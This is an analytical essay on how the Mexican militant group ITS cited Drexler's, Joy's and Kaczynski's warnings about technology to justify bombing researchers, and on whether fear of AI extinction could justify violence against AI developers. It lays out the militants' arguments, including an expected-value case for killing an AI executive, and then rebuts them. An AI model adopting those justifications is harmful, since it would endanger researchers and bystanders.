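Kaczynski began the passage by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. He argued that either the machines would then make their own decisions or humans would keep control of them.

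Kaczynski argued that machines could end up making the decisions without people deliberately handing over power. People would let machines make more and more choices because the results were better, until the system was too complex for anyone to run and switching it off "would amount to suicide". If humans kept control, it would belong to a tiny elite, because the large machines would be theirs and nobody would need the labour of the masses. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless. If it were kind, it would keep them healthy and entertained and engineer away their need for anything harder, which Kaczynski thought would make them domestic animals.

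Two newspapers printed the manifesto in 1995, hoping to end the bombings. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, later quoted this passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) without naming its author until the next page. Joy read the passage in a partial preprint that Kurzweil gave him in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. It troubled him more than anything else in the book, and he began showing it to friends and watching their reactions when they reached the author's name.

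Joy then quoted it at length in his own essay. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and recalled that one of the bombs had seriously injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy had felt that he could easily be the next target. But he thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not refute the argument, and he admitted that he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

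People noticed the quotation at once. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had pounced on it although Joy's thesis was about something else. Markoff reported that Joy insisted he was no Luddite but believed technologists had not properly addressed the issues Kaczynski raised. A reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future*, a collection of essays, agreed that he was clearly no Luddite and joked in brackets, eleven years before militants took up his warnings, that Luddites "may have gleefully jumped on the Joy bandwagon".

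Kurzweil disagreed with the conclusion Joy drew from the passage Kurzweil had circulated. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that the new technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would work better than relinquishment.

After quoting Joy on grey goo, ITS asked what could have driven him, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, to think so hard about these matters, and answered by printing his paragraphs on Kaczynski. It concluded that, whatever else one might say about him, Kaczynski "has Reason", apparently a literal translation of the Spanish for "is right".

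This overstates Kaczynski's influence on Joy. His passage was one of several influences, along with Kurzweil's predictions and the news about molecular electronics. ITS also broadened Joy's concession. In its version, Joy finds that Kaczynski's "reasoning is worthy of attention", without saying that he meant a single passage. "Attention" is arguably weaker praise than "merit", so the change may be a translator's, but it extends Joy's comment from a few paragraphs about intelligent machines to Kaczynski's reasoning in general.

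Those paragraphs include no mention of replicators or grey goo and no argument for bombing anyone. Joy could accept every step of their reasoning and still reject the rest of the manifesto, as he did.

The support is also partly circular. ITS, which already followed Kaczynski, presented Joy as an independent authority who had reached the same conclusion, but Joy had reached it by reading Kaczynski. Joy's agreement still lends the argument some support, because he knew about computers, had good reason to hate Kaczynski, and found similar ideas in Moravec, who had nothing to do with the manifesto. He was a hostile reader who thought one of its arguments deserved an answer.

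ITS printed Joy's condemnation of the bombings almost in full. It dropped the sentence in which he says he is "no apologist for Kaczynski", but kept his references to the three deaths, his injured friend and his fear of being next, as well as the charge of murderous madness. ITS did not comment on that charge, but it disputed the word "Luddite" in a footnote. It said the Luddites were artisans who broke machines because they had lost their jobs, whereas Kaczynski had a real critique of technology and so was "more than that".

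Joy unequivocally condemned bombing scientists, and ITS published his condemnation in a communiqué claiming responsibility for a bomb that had just injured two of them. The condemnation probably made the quotation more useful to the group, because a concession is more impressive from a frightened opponent than from a supporter.

### Kroto, Small and some others

Harold Kroto shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. ITS took two remarks from a talk he gave at the Public University of Navarre, in Spain, in March 2011. In one, Kroto said that European governments and the United States were spending large sums on nanotechnology to find out, for example, how to make their planes invisible. In the other, he said that if we could go back to 1910 and skip the century's chemistry research, we could have avoided napalm and the atomic bomb.

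ITS concluded from these remarks that Kroto "knows and clearly states" that an environmental or human catastrophe is on its way. He did not state this. The first remark is a complaint about military budgets, and the second is about weapons that already exist. One can plausibly argue by analogy that nanotechnology will produce its own equivalent of napalm, but ITS made that argument, not Kroto. He objected to fighter planes, but he thought technology was humanity's only hope, as long as it was guided by humanitarian aims and not profit.

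In the part of the communiqué about computers, ITS cited Gary Small, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that excessive internet use damages the way the brain works and makes people worse at talking face to face. Small's public profiles describe his findings in more neutral terms. According to the World Science Festival, his team was the first to reveal that searching the internet may lead to rapid and significant "alterations" in the brain's circuitry. Big Think's *Gary Small* uses the word "changes" instead. Learning anything alters the brain's circuits, so an alteration is not necessarily damage. ITS gave as its source an interview titled "Does the Internet speed up the brain?", a title that does not suggest Small described only harms.

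Small had not warned of a catastrophe, and ITS more or less conceded that he was not on its side. It wrote that he had spoken out so that such problems could be solved and science fiction achieved, not because he disapproved of technology. It also accused him and others of working towards control of the brain by remote control. The accusation had a slight basis, since Big Think reports Small's prediction that people will one day wear a headband that reads their thoughts. ITS therefore used Small both as a witness to the harm and as one of the people causing it.

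In 2010, a third scientist, Mark Gasson of the University of Reading, deliberately infected a chip implanted in his body with a computer virus to show that this was possible. ITS presented the infection as the first failure of such implants.

ITS overlooked some warnings that would have suited it better. In the same communiqué, it attacked the investor Peter Thiel for funding artificial intelligence and life-extension research, and named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as his ally. That institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been arguing for years that a badly designed artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, but ITS treated it simply as a group of technologists.

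ITS's footnotes on nanotechnology are also lopsided. The most immediate worry in 2011 was that some nanoparticles might be toxic. Many researchers in the field shared it, and Phillips found that most of them acknowledged legitimate concerns about health and the environment. ITS wrote a good deal about contamination but cited no toxicologist. It cited experts only on grey goo, the danger with the least evidence.

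### The fourth communiqué's defence

In its fourth communiqué, in September 2011, ITS answered critics who had called its predictions paranoid and exaggerated, responding in particular to an essay by an engineering graduate. Here it used scientific warnings in a different way. Decades earlier, ITS wrote, people had said that nothing would go wrong with nuclear energy and that the ecologists who warned about it were crazy. Accidents followed in Russia, England, the United States, Ukraine, Brazil, Spain and Japan, from 1957 to the beginning of 2011. ITS asked where nanotechnology would lead if nuclear energy had led to this.

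The accidents were real, though Brazil's worst, at Goiânia in 1987, involved an abandoned radiotherapy machine, not a reactor. They show that confident experts can be wrong about a technology, but not that any particular warning is right, because ITS picked an example in which the pessimists had a point. Gerardo Herrera Corral, the physicist whose brother was injured at Monterrey Tec, gave Phillips an example in which the pessimists were wrong. Some people had feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva where he worked, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The laboratory set up a committee, published papers on the risk and answered thousands of emails. The collider has been running for years without incident.

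Reactors existed, so people could study how they failed, but grey goo would have required a machine that nobody knew how to make.

The warnings ITS credited here came from ecologists, who were not speaking against their own interests, and ITS could have made a better case with warnings from physicists. *The Invisible Future* points out that Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the first atomic bomb, warned about the dangers of the nuclear age with unrivalled knowledge of the subject. ITS cited Joy's essay but did not use its several pages on Oppenheimer.

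When asked whether it had copied Kaczynski, ITS replied that Stirner, Rand, Nietzsche, Orwell, Kaczynski and "some scientists" appeared in its texts "only for references", and that it need not agree with all their positions. An author can quote Drexler on physics without sharing his hopes. But in the August communiqué, ITS had relied on Drexler's expertise to persuade readers that grey goo was a real danger, and he was just as qualified to discuss the safeguards he described in the same book. ITS gave no reason, beyond its general suspicion of scientists, for trusting his judgement about the danger while ignoring what he said about the safeguards.

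ITS then used neuroscience to excuse the copying. It claimed that the brain's mirror neurons require people to imitate before they can become original. Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. They do not compel anyone to imitate. ITS used the finding much as it had used Kroto's remarks, as authority for a conclusion the scientists had not reached.

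### Using ETC Group's research while despising ETC Group

In a footnote to the fourth communiqué, ITS recommended a report on the regulation and geopolitics of nanotechnology that ETC Group had published that May. "The information is good", it wrote. But it called the group's members leftists and an "Anti-nanotechnology Greenpeace", and reworked the group's initials into "Eco-traitors Tending toward the Civilized". ITS objected that the group opposed nanomaterials to save its own society and stuck to legal methods.

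ITS objected to reform itself because it believed that every improvement in regulation helped the technological system adjust and survive. By that reasoning, a campaign that made nanotechnology safer would be counterproductive. ETC Group and ITS could therefore agree on a list of dangers but want opposite things done about them. ITS acted on this view in November 2011, when it sent an incendiary parcel to Greenpeace Mexico, whose campaigning it called hypocritical.

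ETC Group could do little about ITS recommending its research. Silvia Ribeiro, who had condemned the bombings, told Phillips that the group had no links to ITS. A biotechnologist at Cinvestav, whose laboratory arsonists had burned, feared that extremists might adopt views like ETC Group's and use them to support their actions, though she did not accuse the group of any part in the fire. *Nature* printed her worry in August 2012, eleven months after ITS began recommending ETC Group's research.

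### Kaczynski, Zurich and Genoa

ITS habitually cited scientists to support its claims, which was not typical of the militants it admired. Kaczynski relied on them less. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), a book he wrote in prison, he discussed technologists, especially Kurzweil, mostly to ridicule their hopes of living forever. He did draw on scientists' reports of particular dangers, such as climate change. But he based his argument that technological society will destroy itself on his own theory rather than on warnings from Drexler or Joy. According to this theory, powerful organizations compete for short-term advantage until they have wrecked the conditions for complex life.

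In April 2010 Swiss police stopped three people on their way to bomb the nanotechnology laboratory that IBM was building near Zurich. They were carrying letters claiming responsibility for the attack. There is no sign that they relied on a scientist's warning. Phillips attributes the attempt to the same network of "anti-civilization" anarchists as the Mexican bombings. ITS declared its affinity with the prisoners in the fourth communiqué, while noting some differences with their reasoning. Neither mentions such a warning in connection with the attempt.

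In May 2012, two anarchists in Genoa shot Roberto Adinolfi in the leg. He ran Ansaldo Nucleare, an Italian nuclear engineering company. Phillips reports that the attack was aimed at its parent company, Finmeccanica, for Finmeccanica's links to nanotechnology. But in the parts of the claim of responsibility that newspapers printed, the attackers wrote mainly about nuclear power. They accused science of pushing humanity towards self-destruction and predicted that a European Fukushima was only a matter of time. The printed parts quote no scientist's warning and, like the nuclear argument in ITS's fourth communiqué, rely on a disaster that had already happened.

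In March 2014, ITS issued a communiqué that disowned the grey goo scenario and quoted from the statements in which the two Italians took responsibility for shooting Adinolfi. ITS said that it did not share all their ideas, but that their words and actions coincided with its own.

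## The argument from a scientist's warning to an attack

ITS never set out its reasoning step by step. Its August 2011 communiqué went from Drexler and Joy to a list of projects at Monterrey Tec and then to the bomb, without explaining how they were connected. A full version of the argument needs five premises.

1. The technology could destroy life on Earth. Drexler and Joy both said this about replicators.
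2. The technology's own experts concede the danger. This is ITS's description of Drexler and Joy, and it fits them fairly well.
3. Neither voluntary restraint nor law will stop the technology. ITS asserted this against Joy, who had proposed relinquishment.
4. The individuals who develop the technology are responsible for the danger. Joy felt something like this about his own future work. ITS extended it to whole university departments.
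5. Violence against those individuals is a permissible and useful defence. Only the militants said this.

The militants took their account of the danger from scientists' warnings, but they added nearly all of the argument for responding with a bomb. Someone who accepts that the danger is real can instead respond as Drexler did, by looking for safer designs, or as Joy did, by asking for treaties and inspections.

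The argument also has a gap even if its premises are true. "The technology" in the first premise is self-copying machines, which nobody ITS attacked was building. ITS needed a further premise, that its victims' research was leading to such machines, and offered little support for this beyond asserting that one development would bring on the next.

### How likely, and on whose word

Drexler's point about the laws of physics shows only that runaway replicators are possible. If that were enough to justify an attack, a militant could also have justified bombing the Large Hadron Collider because some people feared it would create a black hole. Drexler gave no probability in his passage on grey goo, and the figure Joy took from John Leslie covered human extinction from all causes.

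A militant might reply that a small probability is enough when everyone's life is at stake, but that is true only for some measures. A remote chance of grey goo could justify funding research into the danger, or banning replicators that can live in the wild, because those measures do little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A bomb does harm whether or not the danger is real. And when a risk is this speculative, it's hard to know whether an attack would reduce or increase it, since a researcher killed in the attack might have worked on the defence.

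Expert testimony can't fill this gap, because experts deserve trust mainly on questions where evidence has tested their judgement. Drexler could say with some authority how many atoms a replicator might need, but nobody had a record of correctly predicting whether people would build one or what it would do outdoors. Joy guessed that somebody would quite likely make an assembler within 20 years, and he was wrong.

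"Its own experts concede" also suggests that the profession as a whole admits the danger. ITS quoted two people who had warned about replicators and ignored Smalley, who thought they couldn't work. The premise is much stronger for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) to a statement in which several hundred academic scientists, Nobel laureates, retired admirals and others call AI an extinction risk. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. A person who attacked an AI developer today would have better support for the first two premises than ITS had, but would still have to defend the other three.

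### Whether anyone could hold the technology back

ITS assumed that technology never stops. It could have quoted some of Joy's most optimistic critics in support. In a version of his reply to Joy published in Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. More had co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to transcend human limits. But Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", and he called Kaczynski's tactics senseless.

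The best-known case of scientists restraining their own research involved recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines the next year.

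Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause research when they are worried, but it only weakly supports the idea that they can give up a field. The general pause lasted only about seven months. The participants mostly left biological weapons out of the discussion, and the American guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. Officials relaxed the guidelines within a few years as the feared accidents failed to occur. Joy thought physicists had done badly during the Second World War, and Markoff quotes him calling the parallels with the present "troubling".

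Governments have had some success too. Yudkowsky notes that in the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from getting nuclear weapons. Treaties and diplomacy then slowed their spread for decades without one. A commenter on his essay objected that this effort followed Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, so it may take a disaster or a near miss before countries cooperate. Slowing the spread of weapons is also easier than preventing the weapons altogether.

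ITS therefore overstated the premise, though it is true that restraint is difficult and often comes late. Grey goo should have been one of the easier cases for restraint, since no company stood to profit from it. More than ten years before the Monterrey Tec bombing, the Foresight Institute had published guidelines against building replicators that can survive in the wild.

ITS dismisses relinquishment on the grounds that other scientists would replace any who resigned. This reasoning undermines its own strategy, because others would also replace any scientists killed by a bomb. A militant who relies on the fifth premise has to explain why the field can replace a researcher who resigns but not one who is killed.

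### Whether a researcher is a legitimate target

Philosophers say that a person is *liable* to defensive harm if they have acted in a way that means the harm would not violate their rights. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes this from desert. Desert, unlike liability, gives a reason to kill someone even when killing them is unnecessary.

McMahan argues that people can become liable without meaning any harm. In his example, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through bad luck and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows up the car. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do so, because the driver chose to drive, knowing that it carried a tiny risk to others. This is one of the more useful of the main accounts of liability for ITS, because it doesn't require the researchers to be wicked.

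McMahan's argument still doesn't apply to the researchers at Monterrey Tec. The pedestrian may act because the car is already heading for her. McMahan doesn't suggest that she may blow up careful drivers because one of them might someday lose control. No replicator existed in 2011, so the researchers were at most comparable to careful drivers who still had control of their cars.

They also had little reason to expect the danger. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a terrorist secretly rigs a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan holds that the caller is not liable, because he had no reason at all to suspect that phoning someone could kill. A chemist who makes composites is much more like the caller than the driver.

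The researchers could not defend themselves just by saying that each contributed very little. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a share of a $20 reward. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. But unlike anyone ITS attacked, these helpers are taking part in a murder that is already under way and could be killed to save the victim.

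AI developers are a harder case, because some of them say publicly that their field could cause human extinction and continue to work in it. Unlike the caller, they can't plead ignorance. That is a strong reason to regulate them and hold them to account, but it doesn't make them legitimate targets. A person is liable to attack only if harming them would avert a threat, so the case for an attack depends on what it would achieve.

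### The conditions on defensive force

*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) reports that philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence: the threat is unjustified, there is some reason to prefer the defender's interests to the target's, and the force is both proportionate and necessary. The law usually adds that the threat must be imminent, and writers on war often add a reasonable prospect of success.

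Imminence is the condition ITS most obviously failed to meet, but also the one scholars dispute most. States face the same difficulty when they kill suspected terrorists. Christopher (2022), in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, points out that the target usually poses no imminent threat at the time, so the killing can be justified as self-defence only by loosening or dropping the requirement. The legal article *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping it, because when force is the only way to prevent an attack, a victim who has to wait may be killed.

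This is a good argument, and a militant who expects extinction could similarly argue that by the time the danger is imminent, it will be too late to act. But the argument assumes that only force will work, which is very hard to know when the danger is years away. In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara proposes distinguishing pre-emptive from preventive war by how certain the wrong is, not how soon it will happen. ITS could not justify its attacks as pre-emptive by either test, since grey goo was neither near nor certain.

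A defender judges necessity by comparing the available means of averting the threat and how likely each is to work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim, and breaking the attacker's arm has a 10% chance. Killing is probably necessary in that case, but it may not be if breaking the arm has a 70% chance. ITS had alternatives to compare, such as ETC Group's campaign for a moratorium. It objected to reform on the grounds that regulation helps the system survive, but this does not address whether regulation could prevent grey goo.

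An attack is proportionate only if the good it achieves outweighs the harm it does. This looks like the easiest condition to meet because almost any harm seems small beside the loss of all life, but an attack that leaves the danger unchanged achieves nothing that could outweigh a perforated lung. Harm to bystanders requires a much stronger justification than harm to people who are liable, and at least one of ITS's victims, a university security guard, had nothing to do with nanotechnology research. In February 2013, after a parcel injured a postal worker, ITS wrote that such "accidents" might happen again and were a consequence of its war.

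A militant might give up the claim that researchers are liable and argue instead that killing them is the lesser evil. Most people think one may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, although the one has done nothing wrong. McMahan also allows that killing an innocent person might be justified to avert a disaster. The lesser-evil argument is probably the best one available to someone who fears extinction, because the stakes are so large. But it depends entirely on results, and a person who mails a bomb to a university does not know what the result will be, as someone who diverts a trolley does.

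### What remains if the attack is useless

ITS didn't claim such results. From the start, it called its efforts "useless and futile" and said it would rather lose a war against domination than do nothing. It later hoped to destabilize the advance of technology, but that hope did not last. By January 2012 it was writing that the struggle was not a game to win or lose, and it repeated this in March 2014. The fifth premise is that violence is a permissible and useful defence, and ITS had largely abandoned the claim that it is useful.

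Futile violence is not always wrong. Philosophers discuss the case of a man surrounded by a gang that will certainly kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of the gang, but not to save himself. Many people think he is still allowed to shoot. Some philosophers explain this by saying that he is defending his honour or moral status. Edmund Flanigan calls futile resistance a form of protest, and others appeal to punishment or to what the attackers deserve.

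The language of ITS's last communiqué comes close to the idea of honour. ITS wrote that its acts showed that "we have NOT submitted" and that its members remained human rather than robots. But the man in the example shoots people who are trying to kill him, and nobody at Monterrey Tec was trying to kill or enslave the members of ITS. If ITS acted to preserve its self-respect, it injured other people for its own benefit.

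In other passages ITS wrote about punishment. It said in February 2013 that scientists "must pay for what they are doing to the Earth", and imagined a survivor of one of its bombs admitting "I earned it". But people can deserve punishment only for a wrong they have already committed, and grey goo hadn't happened. ITS could point to pollution and deforestation, but it would then have had to show what a specialist in robotics or technology transfer had done to cause them, and it gave its victims no chance to answer the accusation.

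ITS also described attacking the system as a survival instinct, and wrote that it criticized by reason and acted by instinct. An instinct might explain why somebody sends a parcel bomb, but it does not justify injuring the person who opens it.

The group's hopes for the future make the defensive reading even harder to believe. In its seventh communiqué, ITS wrote that it would prefer nature to bring down the industrial system, perhaps through a meteorite, an ice age or a great solar storm. It feared that a collapse caused by technology would leave the planet too polluted to recover. ITS was consistent in preferring wild nature to people, but its concern was very different from Joy's fear that humanity might die out.

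The remaining justifications for an attack are self-respect and punishment. Neither depends on Drexler's replicators, so ITS could have offered both without quoting Drexler or Joy.

### Whether belief in extinction commits anyone to violence

Critics of people who warn about AI often claim that anyone who sincerely expects extinction ought to be violent. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, gives a typical version: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". This is usually a taunt, but there is a serious argument behind it.

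Suppose a woman thinks AI will probably kill everyone within twenty years. She would approve of shooting a gunman to save a classroom of children, and she thinks governments may use force to stop dangerous AI projects, so she can't object to force as such. With about eight billion people alive, if killing one executive lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. It seems to follow that she should support the killing, and that if she refuses, she either doesn't believe her own estimate or lacks the courage to act on it.

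Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks it is likely to kill everyone, describes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* how critics use this argument as a trap. The critics say that people who support violence are dangerous and must be stopped, and that people who condemn it can't mean what they say and can be ignored.

The argument has no bearing on whether extinction is likely. AI could be dangerous even if every believer were logically committed to violence. The argument is also separate from the psychological claim in Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that fear of the end times can cause people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. That claim can be true of frightened people who reason badly.

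The figure of 8,000 lives depends on a guess that the killing would lower the risk. If it instead raised the risk by one in a million, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." High stakes make it more important to know whether the killing would raise or lower the risk, but they aren't evidence of which it would do.

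Yudkowsky argues that violence would not reduce the risk. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, its owners would replace him. If Google abandoned AI research, its researchers would go elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks only a worldwide ban could work, and only governments could enforce one. *You can't trust violence* adds that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make international cooperation harder.

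This is the most important reply, but Yudkowsky overstates it in places. Even a slight delay could be valuable to someone who thinks the extra time might lead to a treaty or better safety methods. One commenter pointed out that "doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "works less well than peaceful methods". The weaker claim is enough, because violence can't be necessary if something less harmful would work better.

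The evidence on protest also supports the weaker claim. A commenter who had reviewed the research cited a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) of experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest made readers more favourable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reports of violent protest had close to no effect, though the data were compatible with a small benefit or a small harm. Another commenter objected that such experiments don't measure the effects of intimidation, and that researchers may be reluctant to publish findings that violence works. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's well-known research also supports nonviolence, but it covers campaigns for independence or regime change, and a campaign to regulate an industry may work differently.

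An objection to attacks based only on their consequences is incomplete, because it leaves open what someone who believes the warning should do if an attack would work. Mowshowitz says political violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, similarly condemned all violence in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), on the ground that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman.

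Many people live by such constraints without anyone doubting their sincerity. Most opponents of abortion who call it murder have never attacked a clinic. Yudkowsky observes that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it.

However, many philosophers who accept a constraint against killing think it can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is the obvious candidate for such an exception. Anyone who allows exceptions therefore has to argue against an attack from its likely effects. Those who reject all exceptions can oppose an attack on the constraint alone, but they have to accept that it would hold even if one murder really would save everybody.

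Critics also accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he has called for an international ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, with an airstrike on an illegal data centre. He replies that lawful force, when it works well, is predictable and avoidable because people know the rules and can stay safe by following them. A commenter objected that states can be lawless too, and that Parliament had the better claim to be upholding the law when it fought Charles I. This is a fair objection to treating every government as legitimate, but Parliament was an organized body acting under publicly known rules. A lone attacker is accountable to no one, and people can't stay safe by learning the attacker's rules.

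A person can be 95% sure that AI will cause extinction and still have very little idea how a murder would change the odds. Yudkowsky gave a related reason for doubt in his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that evolution has left people prone to believe that breaking the rules would benefit everyone when it mainly benefits themselves, so anyone who concludes that the greater good requires a murder should suspect their own reasoning. According to a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he linked to this essay in 2026 when people asked whether he would approve of terrorism if it worked.

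The problem gets worse when many people make the same judgement separately. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about AI, and two colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose an attack would do harm, and 1,000 frightened people each consider it. If each has a 99.9% chance of correctly deciding against it, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 63%. The attacker is then likely to be whoever made the biggest mistake. Someone who favours an attack therefore has good reason to distrust that conclusion if they find that nearly everyone who shares their fears rejects violence.

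Such errors are also very hard to undo. ITS dismissed grey goo as an assumption from a "twisted mind" only after its bomb at Monterrey Tec had injured two people.

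## Whether the warnings moved the attackers or only served as justification

ITS offered Drexler's and Joy's warnings as part of its justification, but it is much harder to establish whether they were also part of its motive. A person can sincerely justify an act with a reason that didn't move them to do it. For example, a man who has hated his neighbour for years might poison the neighbour's dog and tell the court that it bit children. The dog may have bitten children, and the man may have minded, but he would have poisoned it anyway.

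A warning can contribute to an attack in three ways. It can make someone hostile to a technology, direct existing hostility at a particular target, or supply arguments for an attack the militant has already decided on. One way to tell these roles apart is to consider what would have happened if the scientist had never published the warning.

| Role of the warning | What happens without it | What to look for |
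|---|---|---|
| Starting the hostility | No attack | The attacker reads the warning first and turns hostile afterwards |
| Choosing the target | An attack on somebody else | The attacker picks people whose work bears on the danger |
| Supplying arguments | The same attack, with a different communiqué | The attacker cites the warning late and replaces it easily |

A warning can both motivate an attacker and serve as his justification. An attacker who goes looking for arguments may find one that frightens him, and a passage that didn't influence the people who wrote a communiqué could still influence someone who reads it.

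### Toumey's reading and ITS's reply

In October 2013, Chris Toumey, an anthropologist at the University of South Carolina who studied nanotechnology, published "Anti-nanotech violence" in the journal *Nature Nanotechnology*. He interpreted ITS's campaign as based on Drexler's grey goo scenario. According to ITS, he also thought it absurd for the group to attack a field it knew so little about.

This was a reasonable reading of the August 2011 communiqué, in which ITS had called grey goo realistic. Journalists read it similarly. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Anti-Nanotech Terrorists Are Bombing Professors* included the words "Because They Think Nanotechnology Will End the World".

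ITS called Toumey's claim a lie in its eighth communiqué, in March 2014. It said grey goo had "NEVER been our main motivation to begin the attack on nanotechnology in Mexico". It also said that some members had changed their ideas since August 2011, including those about grey goo, and that the group now considered the theory a "simple catastrophic assumption". ITS said it had chosen nanotechnology because the field was growing quickly and would extend economic power over wild nature.

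The denial is weak evidence because ITS had a reason to issue it whether or not it was true. Journalists had laughed at the group for believing in grey goo, and an academic had now said that its whole campaign rested on the idea. Suppose ITS was 95% likely to issue the denial if grey goo had been a minor concern, and 80% likely if grey goo had been the main motive and the group was now embarrassed. A reader who started at 50% should then become only about 54% confident that grey goo had been a minor concern. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make the denial more than weak evidence.

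ITS denied only that grey goo was its "main" motivation, which could be true even if grey goo partly motivated the group.

The statement that some members had changed their minds about grey goo is more informative, because it was awkward for ITS to make. Those members had presumably believed in grey goo in 2011, so ITS was probably not just pretending to be worried. The statement doesn't show whether the worry moved ITS to act.

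In the same communiqué, ITS finally mentioned Drexler's 2004 revision. It claimed that he had declared grey goo "only an illusory idea", but *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* made clear that he still considered runaway replicators possible in theory. ITS exaggerated his reassurance in 2014, as it had exaggerated his warning in 2011. In 2011, the group either knew about the revision and concealed it from its readers, or had never checked whether Drexler still stood by a 25-year-old warning. Either would be odd if grey goo was its main reason for sending bombs, though frightened people often fail to look for good news.

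What ITS wrote and did before anyone ridiculed it is better evidence than the denial. Five tests help to interpret that evidence: whether ITS was hostile before it cited the warning, whether its targets matched the warning, whether the violence stopped when ITS stopped using the warning, whether ITS could have used other arguments to justify the attacks, and whether comparable attackers acted without citing such a warning.

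### Whether the hostility came first

ITS says it sent its first parcel bomb to a university on 14 April 2011. It first cited Drexler and Joy nearly four months later, on 9 August. In between, it published two communiqués and left a second bomb at the same university. The May communiqué began by mentioning Kaczynski's first bomb, in 1978, and cited no scientists.

The hostility probably went back further. In April 2011 ITS wrote that it had declared its war "years ago". In 2014 it said that in 2011, when the group was newly formed, it had experimented with arson against cars, construction machinery and companies before deciding to attack people. Nobody has confirmed these fires, but if they happened, ITS was attacking industry in general before it targeted scientists.

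In February 2013, eight months before Toumey's article appeared, ITS said that animal liberation, earth liberation and insurrectionary anarchism had shaped its early ideas. ITS was explaining its differences with anarchists, not answering people who had mocked its fear of grey goo, so it had less reason to distort its account of those influences.

One complication is that ITS predicted in its April 2011 communiqué that machines would produce other machines, "self-repairing and self-replicating without a hitch". It could have taken this idea from Drexler or Joy without naming them, or from ETC Group, a novel or a newspaper. People often read a book long before they quote it, so ITS may have known the warning well before first citing it.

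But ITS used the idea differently in its April communiqué. It presented the self-copying machines as a step towards "total domination", which would reach its peak with human cloning, and did not predict that they would consume the biosphere. The looming disaster it described was pollution by manufactured nanoparticles, which it said could enter the bloodstream and damage the organs.

The warnings therefore almost certainly did not start ITS's hostility to technology. The dates leave more doubt about whether they started its hostility to nanotechnology, because some version of the replicator idea had reached the group by April.

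### Whether the targets matched the warning

ITS's targets became more varied after August 2011. If the group had chosen them out of fear of grey goo, it should have concentrated on people trying to build molecular machinery. It had aimed its first three bombs at universities it associated with nanotechnology. By the end of 2011 it had also claimed attacks on the director of a farming and forestry institute, Greenpeace and the directors of two newspapers. It later added neurologists and public officials to its targets, and said it had killed a biotechnologist.

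Several of these claims have no independent support, and someone else most likely committed the killing. But even a false claim is evidence about motive, because it shows whom a group wants to be known for attacking. A group that feared replicators above all would have had little reason to boast of murdering a man who studied gut viruses.

ITS made this argument itself in 2014, writing that it had attacked specialists in biotechnology, physics, neuroscience, computing and other fields because it rejected technology and civilization altogether. This explanation was convenient for ITS, but it fits the list of targets much better than Toumey's reading does.

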